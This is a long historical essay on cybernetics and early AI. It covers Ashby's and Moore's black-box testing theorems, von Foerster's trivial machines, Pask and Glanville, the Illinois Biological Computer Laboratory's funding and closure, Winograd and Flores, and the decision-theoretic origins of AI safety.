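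Ashby's investigator records each input and the output that went with it. Everything anyone can learn about the box comes from rearranging this record, "all that, and nothing more". In his worked example, a box has two possible inputs and four possible outputs, *f*, *g*, *h* and *j*, and the record runs to 17 steps. Sorting the steps by input and current output gives a table of eight cells. Seven of the cells each have one consistent next output, so the box behaves like a machine. The eighth is empty because the box started at *g*, left it after one step, and no input would bring it back.

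Ashby called a state inaccessible if the experimenter could not return the machine to it. His most dramatic example was an unfamiliar enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A milder one is an animal that learns. No simple treatment returns it to its untrained state, so psychologists use another animal of the same species. A test can thus irreversibly change the state it was meant to examine. This is reflexivity in the sense that measuring an object changes it, and here there is a method for working out what the measurement has lost.

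Sometimes the record seems inconsistent. Ashby's pendulum starts at 30 degrees and a quarter of a second later is at 10, then at −24 on the other side. But if the experimenter holds it at 10 degrees and lets go, it moves to 3. The pendulum passes through 10 degrees at speed in the first case and starts from rest in the second. If the experimenter records speed as well as angle, every state has a single successor again. A hidden state therefore depends partly on what the observer has left out of the record. This is a precise kind of observer-dependence, in which the observer chooses the variables and the pendulum's motion determines whether they are enough.

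Even a complete table does not determine the machine's mechanism. Ashby cited the mathematician Claude Shannon's result that an unlimited number of different relay networks can produce any given behaviour, so no test from outside can distinguish them.

Ashby also wrote that the experimenter and the box affect each other, "so that the two together form a system with feedback". He published this 18 years before von Foerster distinguished observed from observing systems. But in the rest of Ashby's analysis, the experimenter does little except supply inputs and keep the record.

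### Moore's theorems

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" in 1956. It appeared in a volume edited by Shannon and John McCarthy, who had just coined the term "artificial intelligence", so AI researchers had access to these results from the start.

Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the state and the input together determine the next state. The experimenter is not allowed to look inside. Moore compares this rule to the difference between a psychiatrist and a brain surgeon (quoted in Nizami 2020, *Glanville's 'Black Box'*).

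Suppose the experimenter has the full table of the machine below and only wants to know which state it started in.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

If the machine outputs 1, it is in q4. If it outputs 0, the experimenter has to choose an input. Input 0 sends both q1 and q3 to q4, after which the experimenter can no longer tell which of the two the machine started in. Input 1 sends both q1 and q2 to q3, so the same happens with those two. For any two states, some test can tell them apart, but no single test can tell all the states apart, because the first input of every test destroys information that another test would have needed. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics.

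The problem disappears if the experimenter has two copies of the machine in the same starting state. Giving 0 to one copy and 1 to the other produces a different pair of outputs for each of q1, q2 and q3, which identifies the starting state. The limit therefore applies to a single machine that nobody can copy or reset. It is serious for a psychiatrist, who cannot copy or reset a patient, but much less so for someone who can restart a saved program.

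Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if its number of states is unknown. For any such experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently later.

Such machines are easy to build. One example has a single button, a light that should turn green at every press, and *k* + 1 internal states in a row. Each press moves the machine one state along, and the light turns green for the first *k* presses and red for the next. If *k* = 3, an examiner who stopped after three presses would see only green and wrongly conclude that the machine works as it should. The same can happen with any other *k*.

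Now suppose the examiner knows that the machine has at most *k* states. After *k* green lights, the machine has either been through every state or returned to an earlier one. If it has returned to an earlier state, it will keep repeating the same loop, because there is only one button. Either way, it can't enter an untested state, so the *k* results prove that the light will stay green forever, which they could not do without the limit on the number of states.

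The bound is rarely small. A machine with twenty on-off switches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings, so it could pass a million tests and fail a later one.

Random testing can give an examiner confidence, though not certainty, that a machine rarely fails, provided its chance of failure stays the same from one question to the next. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no failures, the examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a machine that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works for many machines, but not for one that counts its tests, because its chance of failure can change with the count.

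With several buttons, the order of the presses matters too. Moore proved that if two machines with at most *s* states each ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*s* − 1 presses will reveal the difference. Together the machines have at most 2*s* states, which can be sorted into groups whose members no sequence of a given length can tell apart. With no presses, all the states form one group. Allowing one more press either splits a group or changes nothing, and if it changes nothing, longer sequences will not split any groups either. Since there can be at most 2*s* groups, the splitting ends after at most 2*s* − 1 presses.

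An examiner who can reset the machine can therefore learn everything about its behaviour by trying every sequence of that length. For a machine with two buttons, this means only eight sequences of three presses if it has two states, but 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, sequences of 39 presses if it has 20.

Cleverer tests help with many machines, but not all. Moore's example was a combination lock. A lock with two buttons and 20 internal states can stay unlit until someone presses the buttons in one particular 20-press sequence. There are about a million such sequences, and since a wrong attempt gives no hint of the right one, the examiner may have to try nearly all of them.

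### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster called a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input, and non-trivial if its output also depends on an internal state that its past inputs have changed. He thought people wanted their possessions to be trivial, and described a car's warranty as a promise that the car would stay trivial for a certain number of kilometres.

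Nizami reprints von Foerster's example from 1984. A machine accepts letters and answers with 0 or 1. In state I it answers 0 to A and 1 to U or S, and in state II it gives the opposite answers. S also switches the machine to the other state. If the machine starts in state I, someone who tries A several times, then U several times, then S once will get a consistent answer for each letter. A second S then gives 0 instead of 1. The word USA produces 111 or 000 depending on the starting state, a difference von Foerster attributed to "different political persuasions".

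He also counted the machines. With *m* possible inputs and *n* possible outputs, a trivial machine is a list that assigns an output to each input, so there are *nᵐ* of them. If the machine has *s* internal states, its table needs an entry for every combination of state and input, which makes *s·m* entries. Each entry specifies an output and a next state, and there are *s·n* ways to fill it. The number of tables is therefore

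(s·n)^(s·m).

| Inputs, outputs and states | Trivial machines | Tables for machines with states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 2² = 4 | 4⁴ = 256 |
| 4 of each | 4⁴ = 256 | 16¹⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

In "Molecular Ethology", von Foerster counted the rules for outputs separately from the rules for changing state. For two inputs, two outputs and four states, he found 256 output rules and 65,536 state-change rules. Multiplying the two counts gives about 16.8 million complete machines, which matches the formula's result.

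Different tables can describe the same behaviour. Of the 256 tables in the first row, 112 describe machines that behave like trivial ones if they start in state I. In 64 of these the machine never leaves state I, and in the other 48 it can leave, but both states give the same output for each input. The remaining 144 tables each describe a different behaviour, so the 256 tables produce 148 distinct behaviours, four of them trivial.

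### Whether the numbers make testing hopeless

Von Foerster thought these numbers showed that testing such machines was hopeless. In a talk in honour of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he told a story about a small box Ashby had built, with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Ashby gave it to some graduate students and asked them to find out by morning how it worked. At six they were still filling in tables, "pale and green", and Ashby told them to forget it, because there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Stuart Umpleby, another cybernetician, recalls in *Anecdotes* (2013) that the box had two switches and two lights, and that Ashby himself had spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work it out. The two descriptions agree on the inputs and outputs, since two switches have four settings and two lights have four patterns. But a machine with four inputs, four outputs and four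 states has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible tables, far fewer than 10¹²⁶.

Von Foerster's larger mistake was his conclusion that it was "impossible to find out how this machine works". He supported this kind of claim by imagining a computer that checks one candidate machine every microsecond and runs out of time. But one test can eliminate many candidates at once. For example, a person can find a whole number between 1 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with 64 yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time.

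Moore's bound implies that sequences of seven inputs are long enough to identify the four-state box. With four possible inputs, there are 4⁷, or 16,384, such sequences, and trying them all at one input per second would take about 32 hours. The students would also have needed a way to reset the box and the knowledge that it had only four states. Cretu (2019), in *Learning the Ashby Box*, describes building an elementary observer and controller for systems of this type, and notes that Ashby may have meant the box as an environment for an artificial brain to operate in.

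Von Foerster's pessimism is much more reasonable for large machines, since the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of states. It is also right for machines whose size nobody knows. He ridiculed AI researchers who thought they would soon understand the brain, with its more than ten billion neurons. The ridicule may have been fair, but his counting argument cannot establish that, because a brain has structure that is left out of a list of all possible tables, and neuroscientists can look inside it.

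### School tests and predictability

In "Molecular Ethology", von Foerster applied the distinction to animal training. He wrote that when a psychologist reports that a rat has reached criterion in a maze, the experimenter has turned a non-trivial machine into a trivial one. He said the same of schools in a lecture at the University of Colorado in March 1971, printed in *Perception of the future and the future of perception* (von Foerster, 1972). A child enters school as an unpredictable creature, and the school rewards the answers that the teacher already knows. Asked when Napoleon was born, a pupil who says 1769 is marked right and one who says "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is marked wrong, though both name the same year. Von Foerster concluded that a test measures how far the school has trivialised the pupil, and that a perfect score means the pupil is completely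 predictable. He wanted schools to teach children to ask questions whose answers nobody knows.

None of this has been proved, and the last step conflicts with a theorem of Moore's. A perfect score shows that the pupil gave the expected answers that day, but some pupils learn to say what examiners want and express their own views later. The score cannot show that the pupil is a trivial machine, because a non-trivial machine could have given the same answers and might give different ones tomorrow.

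The claim also fails to distinguish two reasons for being predictable. A child who has memorised that 2 times 3 is 6 and a child who understands multiplication will both say six. We can predict the second child's answer to a new problem, but only because we can solve it ourselves. A narrower point about marking still holds. If the examiner fixes the right answers in advance, the score measures agreement with the examiner, and a school that rewards scores will get more agreement but not necessarily more understanding.

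### Pask on systems that can talk

In a 1969 paper on the meaning of cybernetics in the behavioural sciences, Gordon Pask, a British psychologist who built teaching machines, distinguished taciturn systems from language-oriented ones. The observer of a taciturn system watches it in silence and decides what its goal is, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did with their torpedo. A language-oriented system can accept a goal from anyone who speaks its language, and can describe the goals it has. Pask thought an observer had to talk with such a system to study it properly.

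Pask turned this into conversation theory during the 1970s. Its basic unit is an exchange between participants who try to reach agreement about a topic. In its best-known procedure, teachback, the learner explains the topic to the teacher. A learner who understands it should be able to say how to get a result and why the method works. The teacher can then ask about something the learner has just said, so memorised answers soon run out. In Pask's teaching systems, students also showed their understanding by building working models.

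In 1972, Pask and his colleague Bernard Scott published teaching experiments suggesting that a student's score depends on the teaching as well as the student. They had students learn a classification of imaginary animals and noticed that some went step by step while others formed an overall picture first. They then taught the students a second classification, using material that either matched or clashed with each student's style. Those with matching material learned much more. The groups were small, and the result is better evidence about teaching than about testing, but a low score could still reflect a poor match as well as a poor student.

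The distinction between taciturn and language-oriented systems is a proposal about method, and Moore's theorems apply to both kinds, because questions are inputs and answers are outputs. A system could explain itself well in *k* conversations and badly in the next, or describe a goal it does not have. Talking helps the examiner by offering a much wider choice of inputs, but it also gives the system more information about the examiner. Explaining something can change what the speaker thinks about it, so an interview is even less likely than a silent test to leave its subject in its original state.

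### Glanville and the box inside the box

Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes*, shifted attention from the box to the person investigating it. He called a box black when an observer does not know what is going on inside it, and white when the observer believes he does. Both words therefore describe the observer's state of mind. An investigator "whitens" a box by finding a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. *Pask at the Centre* (2023) compares this to ordinary science, because the investigator tests the rule by repetition and prediction. It also points out that the mechanism is still the observer's deduction.

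Glanville then noticed that the box's and the observer's roles are symmetrical. Each one's outputs are the other's inputs, so we could equally regard the observer as a black box that the original box is investigating. Together they form a white box, in the sense that each has a working account of the other. But to a third person outside, the pair is another black box. When this person comes to understand it, they form a new pair with it, which is a black box to the next person outside, and so on. The regress also runs inward, since someone who opens a box finds parts, each known only by how it responds.

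The box and its investigator are symmetric in how they are connected. Ashby had already drawn arrows in both directions, and Nizami notes that Moore described the experimenter as another sequential machine. But this doesn't mean that the box forms an account of its investigator. A thermostat, for example, receives inputs from the person turning its dial but contains no description of that person.

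Glanville (1997) went further, calling the black box a construct that observers invent to explain a change in a signal, with nothing inside to see. Nizami objects that Glanville nevertheless kept referring to the box's mechanism. He also finds that Glanville changed his account of the third person, who in 1982 could reach past the first observer to the original box but in 2009 could not. Nizami explains this change by suggesting that the earlier boxes were trivial machines, which testing leaves unchanged, and the later ones were non-trivial, so the first observer's questions alter what the next observer will find. Glanville did not write this himself, but it shows that the answer depends on whether testing changes the machine.

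Opening a box can teach us something that testing it from outside cannot, though Glanville's regress, an interpretation of what it means to know a mechanism, can easily suggest otherwise. With the machine with the green light, no number of presses could rule out a change at the next one. Someone who opens it and finds twenty on-off switches, with nothing else that can store a state, learns that it has at most 1,048,576 states, a bound that tests from outside could never establish. Glanville could reply that we believe the switches have two positions only because of earlier tests of switches. That is true, but people have tested a great many switches, in other devices and for other purposes, and have good reason to trust what they know about them.

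## 1955–1986: how cybernetics separated from AI and lost its main laboratory

### A name chosen to avoid Wiener

In September 1955, the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation had doubts but gave them $7,500, and the group met in 1956.

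Cybernetics already covered much of this ground, which was partly why McCarthy wanted a different name. More than thirty years later, in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book by historians and sociologists, he wrote that one of his reasons for inventing the term "was to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, which uses continuously varying quantities such as voltages. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

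This is a late recollection, but it fits a technical disagreement that McCarthy described in the same review. He thought the key to AI was to program computers rather than build special machines, and he recalled that this idea was first emphasised publicly at Dartmouth. By his account, Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby did not think in those terms. The break with individual cyberneticians was less complete, since Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth organiser, told McCarthy that McCulloch had influenced him, though Wiener had not.

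Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, dates the split to the Dartmouth meeting. He writes that people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write useful programs parted there and had little contact afterwards. This date is probably too early. Asaro, in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, notes that McCarthy and Minsky attended the first conference on self-organizing systems in 1959, along with McCulloch, Pask and von Foerster. He thinks AI did not firmly separate until the end of the 1960s, partly because of struggles over funding and partly because it had become a discipline with its own institutions.

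In 1955 McCarthy, one of AI's founders, deliberately avoided the name "cybernetics." Second-order cybernetics did not exist yet, so he could not have been rejecting it, but it later took the name he had avoided.

### The Biological Computer Laboratory

In the mid-1950s von Foerster ran a laboratory for electron tubes at the University of Illinois, just as transistors were making them obsolete. He took a sabbatical to study the nervous system with McCulloch at MIT and physiology with Rosenblueth in Mexico. On 1 January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory in the university's electrical engineering department. Ashby was a professor there for a decade, and Pask and Maturana visited.

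*A Brief History of the BCL*, by the historian Albert Müller, lists the laboratory's 25 grants. Seventeen came from the armed forces, 11 of them from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The services then had large budgets for research with no immediate military use, and Müller writes that the laboratory never supplied them with a product they valued. When the Navy suddenly withdrew its support in the early 1960s, the laboratory had to drop its plans for a larger machine, but the Air Force kept the laboratory going.

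None of the 25 grants came from ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for most American AI research from 1962. In the 1960s, one ARPA project at MIT spent roughly $770,000 a year on AI, about a third of its annual budget of $2.3 million. In its main Air Force proposal of 1970, the Illinois laboratory requested $69,875 for the first year. ARPA funded AI without requiring the approval of committees of physicists, psychologists and electrical engineers, and McCarthy thought the field would have grown much more slowly if it had needed that approval.

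In its early years the laboratory built machines, including the Numarete, which counted the objects placed on a grid of 12 by 12 photocells. One set of circuits compared each photocell with its neighbours and responded only at an edge between light and dark. Other circuits worked out the number of objects from the edges. The Numarete cost $1,200 and took a fifth of a second to count the objects. Another machine was a network of artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger with use.

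*Artificial neural nets and BCL* argues that backpropagation, which trains modern neural networks by working out how much each connection contributed to an error, is a version of the "significance feedback" devised at the laboratory. The resemblance would show influence only if the idea passed from Illinois to the people who made backpropagation work. The paper also places the laboratory's contributions to neural networks before its focus on second-order cybernetics, so any influence would not have come from the later ideas.

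Asaro blames the decline of this kind of work on digital computers. Anyone who wanted to extend an Illinois experiment had to spend months building a machine, and two hand-built copies might behave differently. But researchers could copy a program onto tape and run it elsewhere the same day. By the late 1960s, computer simulations dominated the conferences where the laboratory had once shown its machines. AI researchers therefore had a practical reason to lose interest in cybernetics before anyone asked them to think about the observer.

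### Maturana and the turn to language

Maturana had already met the new field and disliked it. While he was working at MIT, Müller writes, his "stubborn" opinions made it hard for him to fit in, and by 1959 he was on difficult terms with Minsky's laboratory. Müller doesn't describe the quarrel, but he quotes a later interview in which Maturana objected that AI researchers who imitate a biological phenomenon without distinguishing it from its description end up imitating the description. For example, a program based on what chess players say about their thinking may reproduce their account without reproducing what their brains do.

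The objection applies to some AI researchers more than others. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who also came to Dartmouth, wanted their programs to explain human thought. McCarthy wrote that he and the others had looked at human behaviour only for clues to effective ways of doing tasks, so by their standard a chess program succeeds if it plays well, even if it doesn't play the way people do.

In the mid-1960s von Foerster visited Maturana in Santiago and invited him to Illinois. The theory of autopoiesis first appeared in reports from the laboratory there. Müller thinks the challenge from Maturana and his Chilean colleagues probably pushed von Foerster toward his radical version of second-order cybernetics.

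Around the same time, von Foerster became more interested in language, which he thought held a society together. He and his colleagues planned a system that people could question in ordinary English from terminals in their daily surroundings. It would reply with an answer or a question leading toward one, and add the user's question to its store of knowledge. Nobody built it, but von Foerster later told Müller that the chances of success had been "extremely good". Language models now do much of what he wanted, but training them takes far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1970.

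The laboratory also began to teach. In autumn 1968, seventy students enrolled in a course they had requested on heuristics, or problem-solving methods. Their final project was *The Whole University Catalog*, an irreverent guide to the university with material on drugs and, according to its critics, obscenities. Hutchinson's *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013) describes how a state senator investigating campus unrest summoned von Foerster to explain it. Von Foerster recalled years later that only tenure had saved his job, and he had annoyed university administrators whose help he would soon need.

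### How the money ran out

The dates in Müller's list of grants show how quickly the money disappeared. Six grants were running in January 1969, three in January 1970, one in January 1971 and none in January 1973.

The trouble began at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, where Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson of the information sciences directorate had supported several cyberneticians, including von Glasersfeld in Georgia. In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller quotes von Glasersfeld's recollection of losing his funding. The office had promised to renew his contract with more money, but on 6 January 1970 he received a telegram saying that there had been no money since December. The Air Force had forced out Wooster and Swanson and was closing their directorate.

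Von Glasersfeld thought the main reason was that they were civilians. The Mansfield Amendment may also have contributed. Congress had passed it on 19 November 1969, seven weeks before the telegram, barring the military from funding basic research without "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Müller describes it as a measure against the Vietnam War, and Umpleby as an attempt to reduce unrest on campuses. It cut off funding for researchers whose work had nothing to do with the war, and the Illinois laboratory had no project that met the new test.

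In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to his colleague Gotthard Günther, a logician, that he was in Washington nearly every second week looking for money. Officials kept closing off the old sources of funding, he wrote, and new ones stayed open only briefly. In August the Air Force office turned down Günther's proposal. The office did give von Foerster one more grant, for the question-answering system.

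| Date | Sponsor | Subject of proposal | Amount requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | US Office of Education | Storing and retrieving information | $139,000 | No further grant |
| August 1970 | Air Force | Question-answering system | $69,875 for the first year | Grant until September 1972 |
| February 1972 | National Science Foundation | Computer system to help citizens solve social problems | $917,841 over four years | Refused |
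| June 1972 | Air Force | Computing with meanings as well as numbers | $99,906 | No grant |
| June 1973 | POINT, a foundation in San Francisco | Book on the cybernetics of cybernetics | $16,000 | Grant until August 1974 |

Von Foerster kept some of the anonymous reviews. A specialist in perception doubted that the proposed machines could cope with even the known range of human mental states. Another reviewer wanted a different programming language, and a third saw little social use in a project mainly about the nature of cognition. The harshest reviewer called the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". This reviewer knew the projects of Terry Winograd and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers at MIT, so Müller suspects a connection with MIT. That is a guess, and one hostile reviewer is not evidence that AI researchers as a group shut the laboratory out. Together,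 the reviews show how hard it was to satisfy experts from several disciplines at once.

By August 1972 the laboratory had one assistant, and von Foerster was paying her himself. In May 1973 the last remaining government agency refused to fund him. The $16,000 from POINT paid for *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, the 1974 anthology in which he defined second-order cybernetics shortly before the laboratory closed.

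### Three dates for the closure

Sources date the end of the laboratory to 1974, 1975 or 1976. Von Foerster gave up his professorship in 1974. His wife Mai wrote that August that he had decided to leave in the autumn, and the University of Illinois Library dates the end of his directorship to the same year. The laboratory stopped its activities in the summer of 1975, according to Hutchinson. *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory* (Maiellaro, 2008), the engineering department's own account, also gives 1975 as the year the laboratory's work ended. The university finished winding it up in 1976, including for the doctoral students who had not yet finished their degrees.

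Letters printed in Müller's later essay show that von Foerster had already retired in 1974. Müller himself writes in the essay that von Foerster retired on his 65th birthday, which fell in 1976, and Umpleby also gives 1976.

### Whether lack of money explains it

Müller concludes in the later essay that the decline was "due to a lack of funding only". Lack of money was the immediate cause, because the laboratory had depended on outside grants even to pay its secretary. But the Mansfield Amendment also applied to ARPA, and the National Research Council found that ARPA's money for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "cease or even diminish much". Those laboratories managed to write the additional reports required and justify their work by its military usefulness.

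In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand speech. The Illinois laboratory had relevant experience. It had built its "artificial ear" for the Air Force a decade earlier, reported a speech decoder in 1967 and still listed speech analysis among its subjects in 1969. But by the time the money became available, von Foerster was proposing computer systems for society.

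This supports Müller's estimate, in an earlier essay, that the laboratory published more directly usable results in its early years than later, when von Foerster's interest in the theory of knowledge grew. The laboratory belonged to an engineering department that valued practical work, but the laboratory's later ideas about computing with meaning never got beyond prototypes. Hutchinson, in *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, adds that von Foerster had trouble persuading his Pentagon sponsors of the value of the language project, let alone the philosophy and the experimental teaching.

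The comparison with the AI laboratories is not entirely fair, because they were richer and the ARPA office that supported them survived, while the Air Force directorate did not. If Wooster and Swanson had kept their jobs, von Foerster might have continued for some years. His laboratory closed for lack of money, but he had from 1970 to 1973 to find another sponsor. No government agency took Wooster and Swanson's place, most likely because of the nature of his work.

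The Illinois laboratory also depended heavily on von Foerster, whom Maturana remembered as the "crossing point" of all its studies. Maturana could not recall a meeting of the whole laboratory, and he thought its members did not all understand one another. Nobody was available to succeed von Foerster. The AI centres were producing PhDs who took their field to other universities, while second-order cybernetics had lost most of the people who could have carried it into computer science. Müller cites a report that ten years after the laboratory closed, no one at the university remembered it.

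### Therapy, management, design and sociology

Von Foerster moved to California, where Bateson's connections brought him to the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, a centre of family therapy. Umpleby writes that second-order cybernetics had a significant effect on the field. It's easy to see why it appealed to therapists, who change what they observe. A therapist who asks a family why a child misbehaves has already suggested that the child is the problem, and the family may behave differently as a result. She then has to decide what to do next in the same conversation. Family therapists were still writing about von Foerster's influence on them in his memorial issue of *Kybernetes*.

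Management consultants took up the same ideas somewhat later. They too work inside the organisations they describe, and their clients read the descriptions. The link with design was older. Krippendorff came to Illinois from the Ulm School of Design in Germany. In *Recollections of Heinz von Foerster, a Rhetorical Genius*, he says he had heard of von Foerster through a network of designers. He and Glanville, who trained as an architect, later wrote about design as a cybernetic activity.

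Niklas Luhmann made the observer and self-reference central to *Soziale Systeme* (1984), his general theory of society. He adapted autopoiesis by treating a society as a system of communications that produce further communications. His work brought von Foerster many new readers in the German-speaking world, but they were mostly sociologists.

The American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s and usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 its members decided to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics, which, by Umpleby's account, reduced the membership to about a hundred. AI researchers of the late 1980s were therefore unlikely to encounter them without seeking them out.

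### Winograd and Flores

At least one well-known AI researcher did meet them. Terry Winograd was famous for SHRDLU, a program that could discuss toy blocks on a simulated table and move them on request. He sat with Pask, Maturana and von Foerster on the first editorial board of *Cybernetic*, a journal that the American Society for Cybernetics started in 1985. The journal's contributing editors included Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, so the separation from AI was never total.

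Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former minister in Chile's government, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* in 1986. They drew on Maturana, the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the theory of speech acts, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or ordering. They argued that programs like SHRDLU work only because a programmer has decided in advance which objects and properties exist, and that such programs cannot go beyond that description when it no longer fits the situation. They took from Maturana the idea that a living thing can act successfully without an internal picture of the world. They also treated language mainly as a way for people to coordinate their actions.

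Winograd and Flores concluded that computers could not understand language as people do, because a speaker makes commitments and a program can't be responsible for keeping them. They argued that designers should therefore build tools that support conversations between people. Flores's company sold such a tool, the Coordinator, which asked office workers to label their messages with types such as "request" or "promise".

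AI researchers took the book seriously. In 1987 *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's leading journal, printed four reviews of it with a reply from Winograd and Flores. William Clancey, who built medical expert systems at Stanford, called a version of his review "a favorable interpretation" and later developed related ideas. *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of the computing journal *Informatica*, still discussed whether "Dreyfus and Winograd" had been right. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher known for arguing that AI would fail, so the pairing suggests computer scientists remembered the book mainly as an argument about what machines cannot do.

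As a forecast, the book has held up poorly, since language models can now discuss almost anything without a programmer first listing the objects in the world. Its point about commitments is harder to dismiss, because people still have to answer for the promises a model generates. But Winograd left AI without developing this point there. He moved to human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and took what he had learned from Maturana with him.

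## 1965–2014: why AI safety was built on decision theory and economics

The founders of AI safety wanted to predict how machines would behave before anyone had built them, so they had no data or design to study. This made most of cybernetics hard to use, because Ashby's method requires a black box to experiment on and Pask's requires a partner who can answer. The founders looked instead for claims that would be true of any sufficiently capable machine, whatever was inside it. They borrowed a theory of this kind that economists had already developed about people.

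### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Histories of the field usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

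Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because his definition of the machine allows both shrinking and growing improvements. If each improvement is half the size of the one before it (1, then 0.5, then 0.25), the total never exceeds 2. If each is 1.5 times the size of the one before, the total grows without limit.

Good was also unsure whether the machine would benefit anyone. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might help humanity survive indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

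Good guessed at the machine's design, though he offered no blueprint. He expected a huge artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and he thought people would teach it much as they teach a child. It would also need to be very good at ordinary language. This describes today's language models fairly well. He wrote of later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The founders of AI safety instead assumed as little as possible about the design and tried to work out the principles on which any very capable machine would act.

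### A cybernetician among the founders

Good belonged to the Ratio Club, a cybernetics dining club that met from 1949 to 1955, usually in the basement of a London hospital, with a reunion in 1958. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* includes him in its "definitive list" of 21 members. John Bates, the neurologist who ran the club, wanted only people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". He also barred professors, so that nobody would feel inhibited in an argument. Ashby was at the first meeting, and Turing, for whom Good had worked as a wartime codebreaker, was also a member.

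Good's reference list shows that he read the cyberneticians as well as dining with them. He cited Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, a paper on meaning and information from the tenth Macy conference, and a chapter by Donald MacKay, another member of the club, from the volume in which Moore published his theorems. He also cited Pask's 1964 discussion of artificial intelligence and self-organisation. He cited von Foerster only as an editor, and did not cite Bateson or Maturana. Good called the brain "a complex communication and control system", which is close to Wiener's definition of cybernetics.

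Good finished the article in 1964, three years before Mead's address, so he had no second-order cybernetics to cite. The list shows that he was familiar with the cybernetics of his day when he wrote AI safety's first founding text, so whatever separated the two fields happened later.

The same article also contains the idea that replaced cybernetics. Good was a Bayesian, meaning he treated probabilities as degrees of belief and revised them as evidence came in. He mentioned a "principle of rationality", to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He added that a reasoner should account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

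Later authors remembered the intelligence explosion and the rationality better than the neural network. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, quotes Good's paragraph on the explosion in full. Its account of ideas from before 2000 also discusses Turing and von Neumann, but not Wiener or Ashby. Good and Turing had belonged to the Ratio Club and von Neumann to the core of the Macy group, so the field kept several people from cybernetics among its ancestors, though not because of their part in cybernetics.

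### Expected utility and its four axioms

Burden and colleagues write that the field turned from speculation to decision theory in the 2000s, following a broader trend in AI research. AI researchers had come to describe their systems as rational agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. A newcomer who learned AI from the standard textbooks therefore learned some economics too, but probably no cybernetics.

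For money the calculation is simple. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. But people care about other things than money, and rarely know the true chances. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, which measure how much an agent wants each outcome, and the chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an action *a* is

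EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(sₐ),

where Cr(s) is how strongly the agent believes that the world is in state *s*, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if it does *a* in that state.

It isn't obvious that anyone's wants can be put on a single scale, as McCulloch objected when Savage presented his theory to the Macy group. In the 1940s, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, or axioms. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) uses a version of this theorem with four axioms.

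| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Being unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even after a small rise in the lawyer's pay |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other is worse | Refusing any risk of C, however small, for the sake of getting A instead of B |
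| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of C | Preferring A to B, but B to A once each comes with a 50% chance of C |

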